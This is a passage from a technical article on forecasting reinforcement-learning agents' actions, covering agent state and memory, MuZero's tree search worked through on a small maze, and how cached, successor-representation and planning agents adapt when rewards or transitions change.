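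The environment can also serve as memory. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, with or without a visible path. A simple value-based agent with 16 weights per action and a visible shortest path earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. If the lamp at the entrance left a green or red mark on the floor at J, the agent would not need to remember the lamp, and the view from J would be enough for the forecaster too.

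Poor memory can also make an agent random. When the agent state leaves out something relevant, a random policy may beat every deterministic policy that uses the same state. Sinha and Mahajan give an example with three hidden states, two actions and no observations. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the best fixed policy takes the second action with probability about 0.39. Anyone predicting that agent one step at a time will be wrong at least about 39% of the time, because the agent has no memory that would determine its choice.

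### Other parts of the state

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) divides the agent state into a summary of the current situation, knowledge about the environment, and data that serve only the agent's own computations. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) gives clock readings and internally generated random numbers as examples of such data.

| Part of the state | Example at J | Cost of leaving it out |
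|---|---|---|
| Time left | In the original maze with one extra room on the left, left is worth 8.1 but takes three moves. Right is worth 7.2 and takes two. | "Left" is wrong when exactly two moves remain |
| Goal input | An operator names the box to visit, each equally often | Any forecast is wrong half the time |
| Stored random choice | The agent picks one of ten value networks for the episode, and seven of them favour left | "Left" is wrong in 30% of episodes |
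| Random seed | The agent is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 | "Left" is wrong 5% of the time |

The stored random choice comes from a design called ensemble-DQN. The agent keeps several value networks, picks one at random, and acts greedily on its values for a fixed number of steps before picking again. If it visits J twice in that period, it makes the same choice both times. A forecaster who treated the visits as independent 70/30 draws would put the chance of a repeat at 0.58. The seed matters because most programs compute their "random" numbers by a fixed procedure, so someone who knows the seed and how many numbers the program has used can reproduce the next one.

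An agent's actions can depend on the time step, which often gets too little attention. In another example from Sinha and Mahajan, an agent moves along a row of cells in two colours. The correct action gives a reward of 1 and moves it forward, while the wrong one gives −1 and sends it back to the start. Cells of the same colour can need different actions. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the best deterministic rule based on colour alone earns a return of about 4.0. An agent that ignores the colours and follows a fixed timetable of actions earns 10, the maximum. The second agent would look erratic to somebody watching only the colours, although the timetable completely determines its behaviour.

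But a deadline in the task doesn't mean the agent can tell how much time is left. According to *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent that can't tell learns as if any state had some chance of ending the episode, so it can't switch to the nearer box when time runs short.

### Information that the agent does not have

A forecaster can also go wrong by using information that the agent doesn't have. Suppose the lamp was always right in the recorded episodes. The contents of the boxes then predict the agent's choice perfectly, and so does the colour of the lamp. Someone who can see into the boxes might conclude that the agent always goes to the prize. If the lamp later starts to fail in 20% of episodes, that rule will be wrong in those episodes. If somebody moves the prize to the other box after the agent has passed a correct lamp, the rule will be wrong every time. A rule based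 on the lamp's colour will be right in both cases.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found this problem in programs that learn a task by predicting what an expert would do. Giving the program more information could make it perform worse, both in standard control tasks and in realistic driving. *CIVIL* (2025) offers a simple illustration. If a cup always stands beside a bowl while a person shows a robot how to make coffee, the robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl, which the person ignored.

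The size of the effect is harder to establish. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reports that a robot policy given every available feature succeeded only 2% of the time. The researchers attribute this to both irrelevant data and the policy's lack of training with the full input. These studies also measure how well the copy does the task, and its mistakes lead it into situations the expert never met. A forecaster who only watches avoids that problem, and may not notice they are relying on the wrong feature until circumstances change.

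The remedy de Haan and colleagues propose is to intervene, either by acting in the environment or by asking the expert. A forecaster who can run the agent has an easy version of this: change one feature, keep the agent's memory the same, and see whether the action probabilities move. (A later section describes an experiment with a tile that agents ignore.)

### Models of the environment, the agent and the two together

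Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) show in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* that how much a predictor has to keep track of depends on whether it is predicting the environment, the agent or both together. In each case, they group histories (records of past actions and observations) that lead to identical predictions. Each group is one state, and no smaller set of states would predict as well.

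| Model | Predicts | Two histories are the same state if |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Observations, for any actions supplied | Every possible sequence of future actions would lead to the same observation probabilities |
| Agent | Actions, for any observations supplied | Every possible sequence of future observations would lead to the same action probabilities |
| Joint | The actions and observations that the two produce together | All future actions and observations have the same probabilities |

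The agent's smallest predictive state can be much smaller than its memory. For example, a lamp might have ten shades of green, each giving a different belief above 0.5. A greedy agent goes left after seeing any of them, so a forecaster at J can treat the ten memories as one if no later choice depends on the shade.

Trained networks sometimes allow a similar reduction. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) converted recurrent policies into finite-state machines, one of which played Pong perfectly with three memory states and ten distinct observations. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) warned that shrinking such a machine as far as possible can merge states with different meanings. This is a bigger problem for understanding the policy than for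 predicting its actions.

Baltieri and colleagues work through an example in which the three models have very different sizes. The environment contains a hidden bit. The action "reset" replaces it with a fair coin toss, and "hold" leaves it alone. After either action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit, say one that is wrong 20% of the time. The agent is a controller that resets, then holds. If the reading after that hold is 1, it holds once more before resetting; otherwise it resets immediately.

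The environment model needs infinitely many states. It must cover any sequence of actions, including a hundred holds in a row. Each further reading of 1 quadruples the odds that the bit is 1, so starting from even odds, the belief rises to 0.8, then 0.94, then 0.98, and never stops changing. Each belief gives a slightly different prediction for the next reading, so each is a separate state.

The agent model needs three states, one for each of the controller's modes: about to reset, about to hold for the first time, and about to hold again. The joint model needs five states. One is enough before a reset, because the reset wipes out the belief. Two are needed before the first hold, when the belief is either 0.8 or 0.2, and two before the second, when it is either 0.94 or 0.5.

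The coupled system needs fewer states than the environment alone because this agent never holds more than twice in a row, so the beliefs that longer runs of holds would produce never arise. It needs more states than the agent alone because it also has to predict the readings. Baltieri and colleagues stress that neither comparison holds in general, and that one usually can't build the joint model just by pairing the states of the other two. They give definitions and proofs about ideal models and leave applications to trained AI systems for future work.

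The three models also differ in which changes to the system they stay accurate under. A five-state model fitted to recordings of this controller would be exact, but it doesn't predict what follows a third hold, so it could fail as soon as someone changed the controller. A noisier sensor would require new probabilities in the joint model, but the three-state model of the agent would still give the right action for any sequence of readings.

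## From a model and values to an action by look-ahead search

An agent with a model can compute the values of its actions when it chooses, instead of looking them up. Its next action then depends on the search as well as on what the agent has learned. Two copies of one agent, with the same networks and in the same state, can choose different actions because one of them searches for longer.

### One-step look-ahead

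An agent with only state values uses the shortest search. It tries each action once in its model and takes the one with the highest predicted reward plus discounted next-state value.

An error in the model can change the choice, as it did when the doors were swapped in the model, even if the error concerns only one door. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that the left door is locked and that pushing it would leave the agent at J. The most it expects from J is 7.2, by going right. Going left therefore scores 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48, which is less than 7.2, so the agent goes right.

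A forecaster needs only a rough idea of what the agent believes. Suppose the agent believes the left door opens with probability $p$ on each push, and its values are consistent with that belief. Left then has the higher value whenever $p$ is above 2/7, or about 0.29, so the forecaster can predict the choice by knowing only whether $p$ is above or below that threshold.

The figure of 6.48 also assumes that the agent's stored value for J fits its model. If the agent still stores V(J) = 9 from when its model had the door open, going left is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the agent pushes a door it believes to be locked. It does the same if it looks two steps ahead, because two failed pushes followed by the stored 9 are worth 0.81 × 9 = 7.29, still more than 7.2. If it looks three steps ahead, the value falls to 6.56, and the agent goes right. So a forecaster who has the model and the values can still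 predict the wrong action if they don't know how far ahead the agent looks.

### How MuZero searches

Checking every possible action sequence soon takes too much computation. With the 18 actions of an Atari controller, there are almost 1.9 million sequences of five actions. Monte Carlo tree search instead uses a limited number of simulations to explore the branches that look most promising.

MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, is the standard example. Its predecessor AlphaZero also used tree search, but as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, it relied on a perfect simulator of the game rules. MuZero learns its own model (the next section looks at how accurate that model is). For each decision it goes through these steps:

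1. Encode. A network turns recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers that forms the root of the tree. For Atari, the input is the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions.
2. Select. From the root, the search picks an action with the formula below, moves to the state that the model predicts, and repeats this until it picks an action it has not yet tried from that state.
3. Expand. The model predicts the reward and the next hidden state for the untried action, and the search adds the new state to the tree.
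4. Evaluate. Another network estimates the new state's value and gives a policy prior, its first guess at how likely each action should be there.
5. Back up. The search adds up the discounted rewards along the path and the discounted value of the new state. It averages the total into the value of each action on the path, counting from that action onward, and adds one to each action's visit count.
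6. Act. After a fixed number of rounds of steps 2 to 5, the agent chooses an action according to how often the search visited each action at the root.

One round of steps 2 to 5 is a *simulation*. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. In Atari, MuZero searched only on every fourth frame and repeated the chosen action in between, so anyone who knows the timing can predict the action on the other three frames by copying it from the frame before.

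The selection formula is

$$\arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)} \right]$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average value that the search has found for the action so far, $P(s,a)$ is its prior probability, and $N(s,a)$ is its visit count. The second term is a bonus for actions that have a high prior and few visits. In MuZero, $c$ starts at 1.25 and rises slowly with the total number of visits. After 100 simulations it has risen by less than 1%.

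When the search ends, the agent draws its action from

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

At temperature $T = 1$, each action's probability is its share of the visits. Lower temperatures favour the most visited action, and its probability approaches 1 as $T$ approaches zero. Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5 and then 0.25 during training on Atari. The values $Q$ don't appear in this formula and affect the choice of action only through their influence on the visits. An action whose estimated value rises late in the search can therefore end with the highest value but few visits, which makes it unlikely to be chosen.

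Someone who opens the tree will find rewards, values and sequences of actions, but not necessarily anything they would recognise as a room or a box. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the hidden states only to support predictions of reward, value and policy. The search also checks which actions are legal only at the root, so deeper branches can contain moves that the real game forbids, and it can carry on past the end of the game. (A later section covers how well forecasters do when they read such sequences as the agent's plan.)

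### The search budget at the junction

The original maze is small enough to run this search by hand. The selection formula works best with values between 0 and 1, so we divide all values by the top prize of 10, which makes left worth 0.9 and right worth 0.72. In this example, the prior wrongly favors right, with 0.7 for right and 0.3 for left. The formula's constant is 1.25, an untried action has a value of 0, and ties go to the action with the higher prior. Every network estimate is exact, so each visit to an action returns its true value.

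Before the first simulation, neither action has been visited, so both scores are 0 and the search goes right because right has the higher prior. Before the second, right scores 0.72 + 0.7 × 1.25 × 1/2 = 1.16 and left scores 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.375. As the search keeps choosing right, right's bonus shrinks and left's grows. Before the eighth simulation, left scores 0.992 and right 1.009. Before the ninth, left scores 1.061 and right 0.995, so the search goes left for the first time. It finds a value of 0.9 there and goes left the next six times too.

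| Simulations | Visits to left | Visits to right | Probability of left, T = 1 | Probability of left, T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 12 | 13 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 28 | 22 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 64 | 36 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 800 | about 674 | about 126 | 0.84 | over 0.99 |

With eight simulations, the agent always goes right, even though its value estimates are perfect. With 100 simulations at $T = 1$, it goes left 64% of the time. A forecaster who used only the values would always be wrong at eight simulations, and one who used only the prior would usually be wrong at 100. If the agent always takes the most visited action, the forecast changes from right to left at around 30 simulations, and left remains the most visited action from the 33rd onward.

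Unlike this example, MuZero rescales values using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far. At J, this would widen the gap between the two doors' values and send the search left sooner. MuZero also adds random noise to the prior at the root to encourage exploration, as Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. With the noise weight they list, 0.25, the prior for left could range from 0.225 to 0.475, and the search would first try left between the fourth and fourteenth simulations. If an operator sets the budget in seconds instead of simulations, the agent's choice of door could depend on how busy the computer is.

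### Visit counts as a compromise

One can approximate the result of all this without running the search. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the visit shares approximate the policy that solves

$$\bar{\pi} = \arg\max_{y} \Big[ \sum_a q_a\, y(a) \;-\; \lambda_N\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, y) \Big], \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

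Here $y$ ranges over all policies at the root, $q_a$ is the value the search has found for action $a$, $P$ is the prior, $N$ is the number of simulations and $|A|$ is the number of actions. The first part of the objective rewards a policy for choosing high-value actions. The rest penalises it for moving away from the prior, and this penalty weakens as $N$ grows.

The argument starts from the selection formula. Define an action's share of visits as $\hat{\pi}(a) = (1 + N(a))/(|A| + N)$, where the extra visit per action avoids division by zero. The score in the selection formula then becomes

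$$q_a + \lambda_N \frac{P(a)}{\hat{\pi}(a)}$$

Grill and colleagues proved that the action with the highest score is also the one whose next visit improves the objective fastest. So each simulation nudges the visit shares toward the solution. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, point out what happens at the solution itself: every action has the same score. If $u$ is that common score, rearranging gives

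$$\bar{\pi}(a) = \lambda_N \frac{P(a)}{u - q_a}$$

and $u$ is the number above the highest $q_a$ that makes the probabilities add to 1.

At J, with 100 simulations, $\lambda_N$ is 0.123 and $u$ is 0.958, so left has probability 0.639. The search visited left 64 times out of 100. For a fixed $\bar{\pi}$, Grill and colleagues bound the difference between $\hat{\pi}$ and $\bar{\pi}$ by $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$, or about one percentage point here. The bound grows with the number of actions, so the approximation needs many more simulations in a game with hundreds of legal moves.

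A forecaster using this formula has to enter the search's value estimates, which may differ from the true values. After eight simulations the search has not tried left and still values it at 0. With that value the formula gives left a probability of 0.11, close to its share $\hat{\pi}$ of 0.10. With the true value of 0.9 the formula gives 0.42, a bad forecast for an agent that always goes right. In deeper trees the search's estimates are also slightly too low, because they average in exploratory visits to worse actions further down.

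Visit counts can also lag behind the values. The ninth simulation raises left's value from 0 to 0.9, and the formula's probability for left jumps to 0.43 at once, while left has only one of the nine visits. After 15 simulations left has seven visits, and its share of visits is again close to the formula's probability. Grill and colleagues gave this lag as one reason to use $\bar{\pi}$ in place of visit counts throughout the algorithm. On the Atari game Ms. Pacman, their version scored much higher than MuZero with five simulations per move, and the scores were comparable from about 24 simulations. With 50 simulations, changing only the rule for acting made no noticeable difference, as one would expect if the two policies are nearly the same by then.

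The prior's influence fades slowly, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines, one of which pays out 60% of the time and the other 40%. The search never stops sampling the worse machine. At J, the formula still gives right a probability of about 5% after 10,000 simulations. An ordinary softmax, weighted by the prior and with $\lambda_N$ as its temperature, makes the forecaster overconfident. At 100 simulations it gives left a probability of 65%, which is fine, but at 800 it gives 96%, when the search goes left only 84% of the time.

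### Different search rules

Frankston and Howard used this result to build a faster search, RMCTS. It uses the formula for $\bar{\pi}$ at every state in the tree, not just at the root, and where it looks next doesn't depend on what it has found so far. At each state, it uses one simulation on the state itself and divides the rest among the actions in proportion to the prior. It then computes values and policies from the leaves of the tree back to the root.

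The RMCTS paper gives a small example with 1,003 simulations, an even prior and $c = 1$. Going left ends the game with a reward of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, where left pays −3 and right pays 2. If the search averaged the second choice according to the prior, it would value going right first at −0.5, and the agent would prefer left. RMCTS first computes an improved policy for the second choice, which picks the −3 less than half a percent of the time. Going right is then worth about 1.98, and the agent takes it with probability 0.984. The two calculations use the same priors and rewards and differ only in how the search passes values back.

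At J, with eight simulations, RMCTS uses one on J and divides the other seven according to the prior, so left always gets two or three. It finds left's value immediately and gives left a probability of about 0.39, whereas MuZero's rule never goes left with that many simulations. RMCTS also runs more simulations in a given time because it can send the network large batches of states. In Othello, Frankston and Howard's ordinary search took 13 milliseconds to run 32 simulations from one position, while RMCTS ran 2,048 in 14 milliseconds. For an agent with a time limit, changing the search code could therefore change the action even if the networks stayed the same.

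Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, uses the same theory in the opposite direction. He starts from exploration rules that have no prior and derives versions that include one. One of them, PUCT-V, selects the action with the highest

$$q_a + c_1 P(a)\,\hat{\sigma}_a \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)} + c_2 P(a) \frac{\log N}{1+N(a)}$$

where $\hat{\sigma}_a$ is the standard deviation of the returns that the search has seen for the action. An action with unpredictable results gets a larger bonus. In the maze the returns never vary, so the middle term is zero. With Weichart's $c_2 = 3$, the search first tries left on the sixth simulation instead of the ninth, and after 800 simulations left has about 91% of the visits instead of 84%.

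On MinAtar, networks trained with PUCT-V outscored those trained with the usual rule in two games with random events, Asterix and Seaquest, and scored about the same in deterministic games. Weichart reports that switching rules takes only three lines of code plus an extra field in the stored data. A forecaster may therefore be unable to tell which rule an agent uses from a description such as "MuZero-style agent".

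### When the prior alone is a good forecast

Running the full search takes a lot of compute, and a forecaster may have only the policy network. The network's prior is often a better guide than the junction example suggests, because the network learns to match the search's visit shares and the next search starts from the improved prior. If the network copied the result of each 100-simulation search exactly, its prior for left at J would go from 0.3 to 0.64, then 0.84, 0.93 and 0.97. By then the search would hardly change the choice. Real networks copy less exactly, and they have to do it across many states at once.

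Schrittwieser and colleagues saw signs of this in Atari. MuZero played well with a single simulation, which means it chose actions from the policy network alone. Adding simulations improved play slightly, up to about 100. In Go, by contrast, play kept improving with searches up to 100 times longer than those used in training.

Hamrick and colleagues measured the effect on eight tasks in 2020. Their agents searched throughout training but sampled their actions from the prior at test time. The median score was 90.3, on a scale where 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is that of the full MuZero.

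| Task | Score with the prior alone |
|---|---|
| Hero (Atari) | 100.3 |
| Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman with varying mazes | 96.8 |
| Cheetah, a simulated running robot | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 92.5 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 88.1 |
| Humanoid, a simulated standing robot | 87.7 |
| Go on a 9 × 9 board | 55.5 |
| Acrobot, a double pendulum to balance upright | 32.6 |

These scores measure reward, but a forecaster needs to predict actions. In 9 × 9 Go, the share of games won fell from 72% to 40% without search, so the search must have been changing moves that mattered. A forecaster who relies on the prior there will miss some of the moves that decide games. A high score is weaker evidence that the prior predicts the agent's actions, because the search could change many actions in Hero without affecting the score if the alternatives are about equally good. One would have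 to compare the two policies state by state to measure how often the prior predicts the action, and Hamrick and colleagues compared only rewards.

A more elaborate forecast using the agent's own components can be worse than one that uses only its prior. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search in trained agents with a breadth-first search, which tries all the actions at one depth before going deeper and ignores the prior. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations of this search try each action once and select the one with the highest value. The agent did much worse this way than when it simply followed its prior, even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value network makes larger errors after actions the agent rarely takes, because it has little experience of what follows. Breadth-first search tries those actions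 anyway and may choose one whose value is overestimated. A forecaster who uses MuZero's value network to predict the action with the highest one-step value will probably make the same mistakes, and would do better to use the prior.

The effect of the search also depends on its budget and model at test time. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents 625 simulations per move, many more than in training, the median score fell by 4.7 percentage points. In Ms. Pacman, searching with the real game simulator instead of the learned model more than doubled the score at 625 simulations, though part of the gain came from information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. The same prior was a reasonable guide to the ordinary agent's performance but a poor one once the agent had a better model and more time to search.

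Unfamiliar situations have a similar effect. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped only slightly, and scores dropped sharply beyond 125 simulations. Searching with the simulator helped more, especially for the agents trained on the fewest mazes. The prior is therefore likely to predict an agent's actions least reliably when the agent has an accurate model but little experience of its surroundings.

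## How an agent responds when rewards or surroundings change

In the original maze, an agent that looks up stored values and an agent that searches a correct model both go left at J every time, so an observer could not tell them apart. They can behave differently once somebody changes a prize or where a door leads. The forecaster then needs to know what each agent stores and where it was when it learned of the change.

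### Two changes to the maze

Take three greedy agents that learned the original maze. The cached agent stores action values and looks them up. The planner stores a model and searches it to the end of the maze before every move. Between these two designs is an agent with a *successor representation*, which stores how often it expects to enter each state later on, counting later visits for less:

$$M(s,a,x) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, \mathbf{1}[S_{t+k+1} = x] \;\Big|\; S_t = s, A_t = a\Big]$$

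It computes an action's value by multiplying these visits by the rewards it currently expects:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_x M(s,a,x)\, w(x)$$

where $w(x)$ is the estimated reward for entering $x$. Going left from J leads to box X on the second step, which counts as 0.9 of a visit, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The experimenter then changes the maze in one of two ways. In a *reward change*, the prize in box X falls to 5. The experimenter starts the agent in room A until it has learned the new prize, then returns it to J. In a *transition change*, the prizes stay at 10 and 8, but room A now leads to box Y and room B to box X. The agent learns this by starting in A and in B. In both cases, the agent does not go through the doors at J between the change and the test.

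| Agent | Values at J after the reward change | Choice | Values at J after the transition change | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached action values | left 9, right 7.2 (both unchanged) | left | left 9, right 7.2 (both unchanged) | left |
| Successor representation | left 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, right 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | right | left 0.9 × 10 = 9, right 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | left |
| Planner | left 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, right 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | right | left 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, right 0.9 × 10 = 9 | right |

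The cached agent learns that going forward from A is now worth 5, but it has not updated the separate value it stores for going left at J. The successor agent stores rewards separately from visits, so a new reward affects every value at once. However, its stored visits from J still lead through A to X, which is wrong after the transition change.

The successor agent can also fail after a reward change, because its expected visits are based on its old policy. Suppose room B has a second exit, which the trained agent never used, leading to an empty box Z. Someone puts a prize of 20 in Z, and the agent discovers it while starting from B. The planner now values going right at 18, but the successor agent multiplies the 20 by zero expected visits and still goes left.

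A planner's choice also depends on how far it searches. An agent that stores state values and looks one step ahead passes both tests, because it has updated its values for A and B. But if there is one more room between J and A, the agent's stored value for that room is still 9 after the reward change. Left then scores 8.1 against 7.2, so the agent goes left.

### Updating cached values without a new visit

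A cached agent can also pass these tests if it replays old experience. Suppose that after the reward change, it replays its memory of going left from J to A. The target for that step is now 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because the agent has already learned that A is worth 5. If each replay moves the stored value a tenth of the way to the target, five replays lower the value of left from 9 to about 7.16, just below the value of right. After the transition change, seven replays of each door reverse the agent's choice.

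Dyna, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* traces to work by Sutton in 1990, makes updates like these from transitions that a learned model generates. Dreamer, a more recent family of agents, trains its actor and critic on rollouts in a learned model. These agents can choose actions without searching, yet their choices in one state can reflect a change they have met only in another. To predict what they will do at J, a forecaster has to know how many updates they have made since the change and which states those updates covered.

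All of this assumes the agent is still learning. Once its parameters are fixed, even the planner keeps going left after both changes, unless an operator gives it a new map or it detects the change from its observations and memory.

### From animal experiments to the LoCA test

Psychologists used tests of this kind on animals first. In the classic design, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then removes the lever and makes the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness. If the rat presses less as soon as the lever returns, it has combined what it knew about the lever with what it has since learned about the food. A rat that presses as much as before behaves like the cached agent.

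Similar experiments on people support the hypothesis that the brain has a habitual system, which credits actions for past rewards, and a deliberative one, which considers what could happen next. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) cites a two-step decision task that Daw and colleagues published in 2011 as a way of separating the two systems. It introduces a test for artificial agents based on the same idea, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA).

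A LoCA environment has two goals, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching T1 pays 4 at first and later only 1, while T2 always pays 2. A one-way passage surrounds T1, so an agent that starts inside it cannot leave. Training has three phases:

1. The agent learns the original task, starting from anywhere.
2. T1 drops to 1, and the agent starts only inside the passage. It can discover the new reward but sees nothing else.
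3. The agent starts from a wider area and can explore everything again.

The main grid has 25 × 4 cells and a discount factor of 0.97. At that discount, the goal with twice the reward is the better choice unless it is at least 23 steps farther away, so a change at one end of the grid reverses the best direction almost everywhere.

During the third phase, van Seijen and colleagues paused training at intervals, started the agent about midway between the goals and recorded the fraction $f_i$ of episodes in which it reached T2 in time. The score is

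$$\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that heads for T2 from the start of the phase scores zero. The table gives regret in thousands of steps, with and without the first two phases as preparation.

| Task and method | No preparation | After the first two phases |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: Sarsa(λ), which learns action values without a model | 30.09 | 14.92 |
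| Grid: Q-learning, also without a model | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| Grid: learned model, all values recomputed at each step | 7.29 | 0 |
| Grid: the same, but learning its model a tenth as fast | 78.79 | 0 |
| Grid: learned model, only the current state's value updated | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Mountain Car: Sarsa(λ) | 12.55 | 7.30 |
| Mountain Car: MuZero, best setting | 15.21 | 2.24 |

The slow model learner is the most useful case for a forecaster because it shows that how quickly an agent learns a task from scratch is a poor guide to how it will react when part of the task changes. Without preparation, this learner did worse than both model-free methods, but after the first two phases it needed no further training.

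In Mountain Car, an underpowered cart must rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was standing nearly still at the bottom. MuZero adapted much faster than Sarsa(λ), but its regret stayed well above the zero that full replanning achieved on the grid. Its regret also depended on how much random noise was added during training to the prior at the root of the search. Across the settings that van Seijen and colleagues list, regret ranged from 2.24 to 6.12. Doubling the search from 50 to 100 simulations made no substantial difference.

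They suggest that MuZero's dependence on its own past policy may be the cause, and a further grid experiment also suggests this. A model that predicted one step ahead had a regret of 1.68. Models that predicted where the agent would be after two or five steps, given only its first action, had regrets of 24.87 and 34.77. Their predictions relied on the agent continuing to follow its old policy, much as the successor representation does. Without preparation, the two- and five-step models learned slightly faster than the one-step model.

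### Agents that take neither route

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified the test. In the second phase, the agent still trains only near T1, but its test episodes can start anywhere. It passes if its average return in those episodes is close to the best possible. It must also have mastered the original task, since otherwise a failure would not be evidence about its ability to adapt.

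The first comparison was between three agents with table-based models, which performed about equally well in the first phase. Two used one-step models and differed only in which state's value they updated at each step. The one that picked states at random passed, and the one that updated only its current state failed. The third also picked states at random but used a two-step model, and it failed.

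The two agents that failed mostly moved back and forth instead of continuing toward T1, and earned nothing. Sarsa(λ) scored higher than both because it still walked to T1 for its reward of 1. A forecaster who expected either failed agent to follow the old policy or the new one would have been wrong.

Stale values can explain the pacing of the agent that updated only its current state. Suppose the cell just outside the passage has a stored value of 3.5 and the cell behind it 3.4, both left over from the first phase, while the first cell inside is now worth 0.9. From the cell just outside, stepping in is worth about 0.9 and stepping back about 3.3, so the agent steps back. Its best neighbour is then the cell it just left, so it returns.

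### Old data and forgotten data

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two deep agents that learn from images. PlaNet chooses actions by searching in its learned model, and DreamerV2 is one of the Dreamer agents described above. Each agent controlled a two-jointed arm that could reach for either of two targets, and neither adapted.

The cause was how they stored experience. Deep agents usually keep recent transitions in a *replay buffer* and train their model on random samples from it. When the buffer was large, records of the old reward at T1 outnumbered records of the new one for a long time, and the model overestimated T1. Wan and colleagues also tried emptying the buffer at the change and refilling it with 50 random episodes. The model then learned the new reward at T1, but its reward predictions everywhere else became completely wrong. Neural networks tend to lose what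 they learned from data they are no longer trained on, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*.

In the maze, suppose that after the reward change the planner's model predicts the average of all the stored prizes from box X, some of them 10 and some 5. The agent keeps choosing left as long as more than 60% of those records are old, and switches to right once the share drops below that. If its buffer then fills with visits to X until the model no longer predicts the 8 in box Y, the agent may switch back to left.

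*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar rise and fall. In a small grid world, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers came close to the best return early in the second phase, then got worse as the buffers discarded older records. Testing these agents only at their early peak would have suggested that they adapt.

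Their remedy is a buffer that discards the oldest record in the new record's neighbourhood, rather than the oldest overall, so new visits to T1 replace old visits to T1 and leave the other records in place. The neighbourhoods are defined by a network that learned early in training which states are only a few steps apart. With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a deep version of Dyna all passed. In Mountain Car, the new buffer held about 30,000 records at the end, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

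At the end of the second phase, DreamerV2 with a large ordinary buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, where the true reward was 1. That prediction was higher than the 2 available at T2, so someone using the agent's reward model would have had reason to expect it to keep going to T1, while someone using the true rewards would have expected it to go to T2.

That work covered only changes in reward. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) added noise to the rewards. In a harder version, they made the area around T1 slippery in the second phase, with a slip probability of 0.2. Their agents group states by reward and keep a separate model and buffer for each group. In a larger-scale design, the groups use separate parts of one network instead of separate models. When a reward looks unfamiliar, the agent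 finds the group it came from, clears that group's old records and retrains only that group's model. They report that this lets deep Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer adapt to local changes.

Two papers from 2026 apply similar ideas to robots whose bodies or loads change. The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, which builds on DreamerV3, monitors its model's prediction error and discards old data when it detects a change. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* finds that how much old data an agent should keep depends on a change's pattern over time as well as its size. Predicting how soon such an agent will change its behaviour therefore requires details of its replay buffer and change detector, which are not part of its policy.

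Some designs let an agent learn about only one type of change. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) describes an agent that, in a new environment, updates its predictions of what follows each action but keeps its reward predictor frozen. In the maze, an agent like this could learn that room A now leads to box Y, but not that the prize in box X has fallen to 5. An agent that uses the successor representation has the opposite limitation, adapting more easily to changes in reward than to changes in where actions lead.

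### Models that predict only what matters for value

PlaNet and Dreamer learn to predict their observations, but MuZero trains its model to predict only rewards, values and policies. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues introduced the theory behind this choice, the principle of *value equivalence*, which allows a model to be wrong about anything that doesn't affect value.

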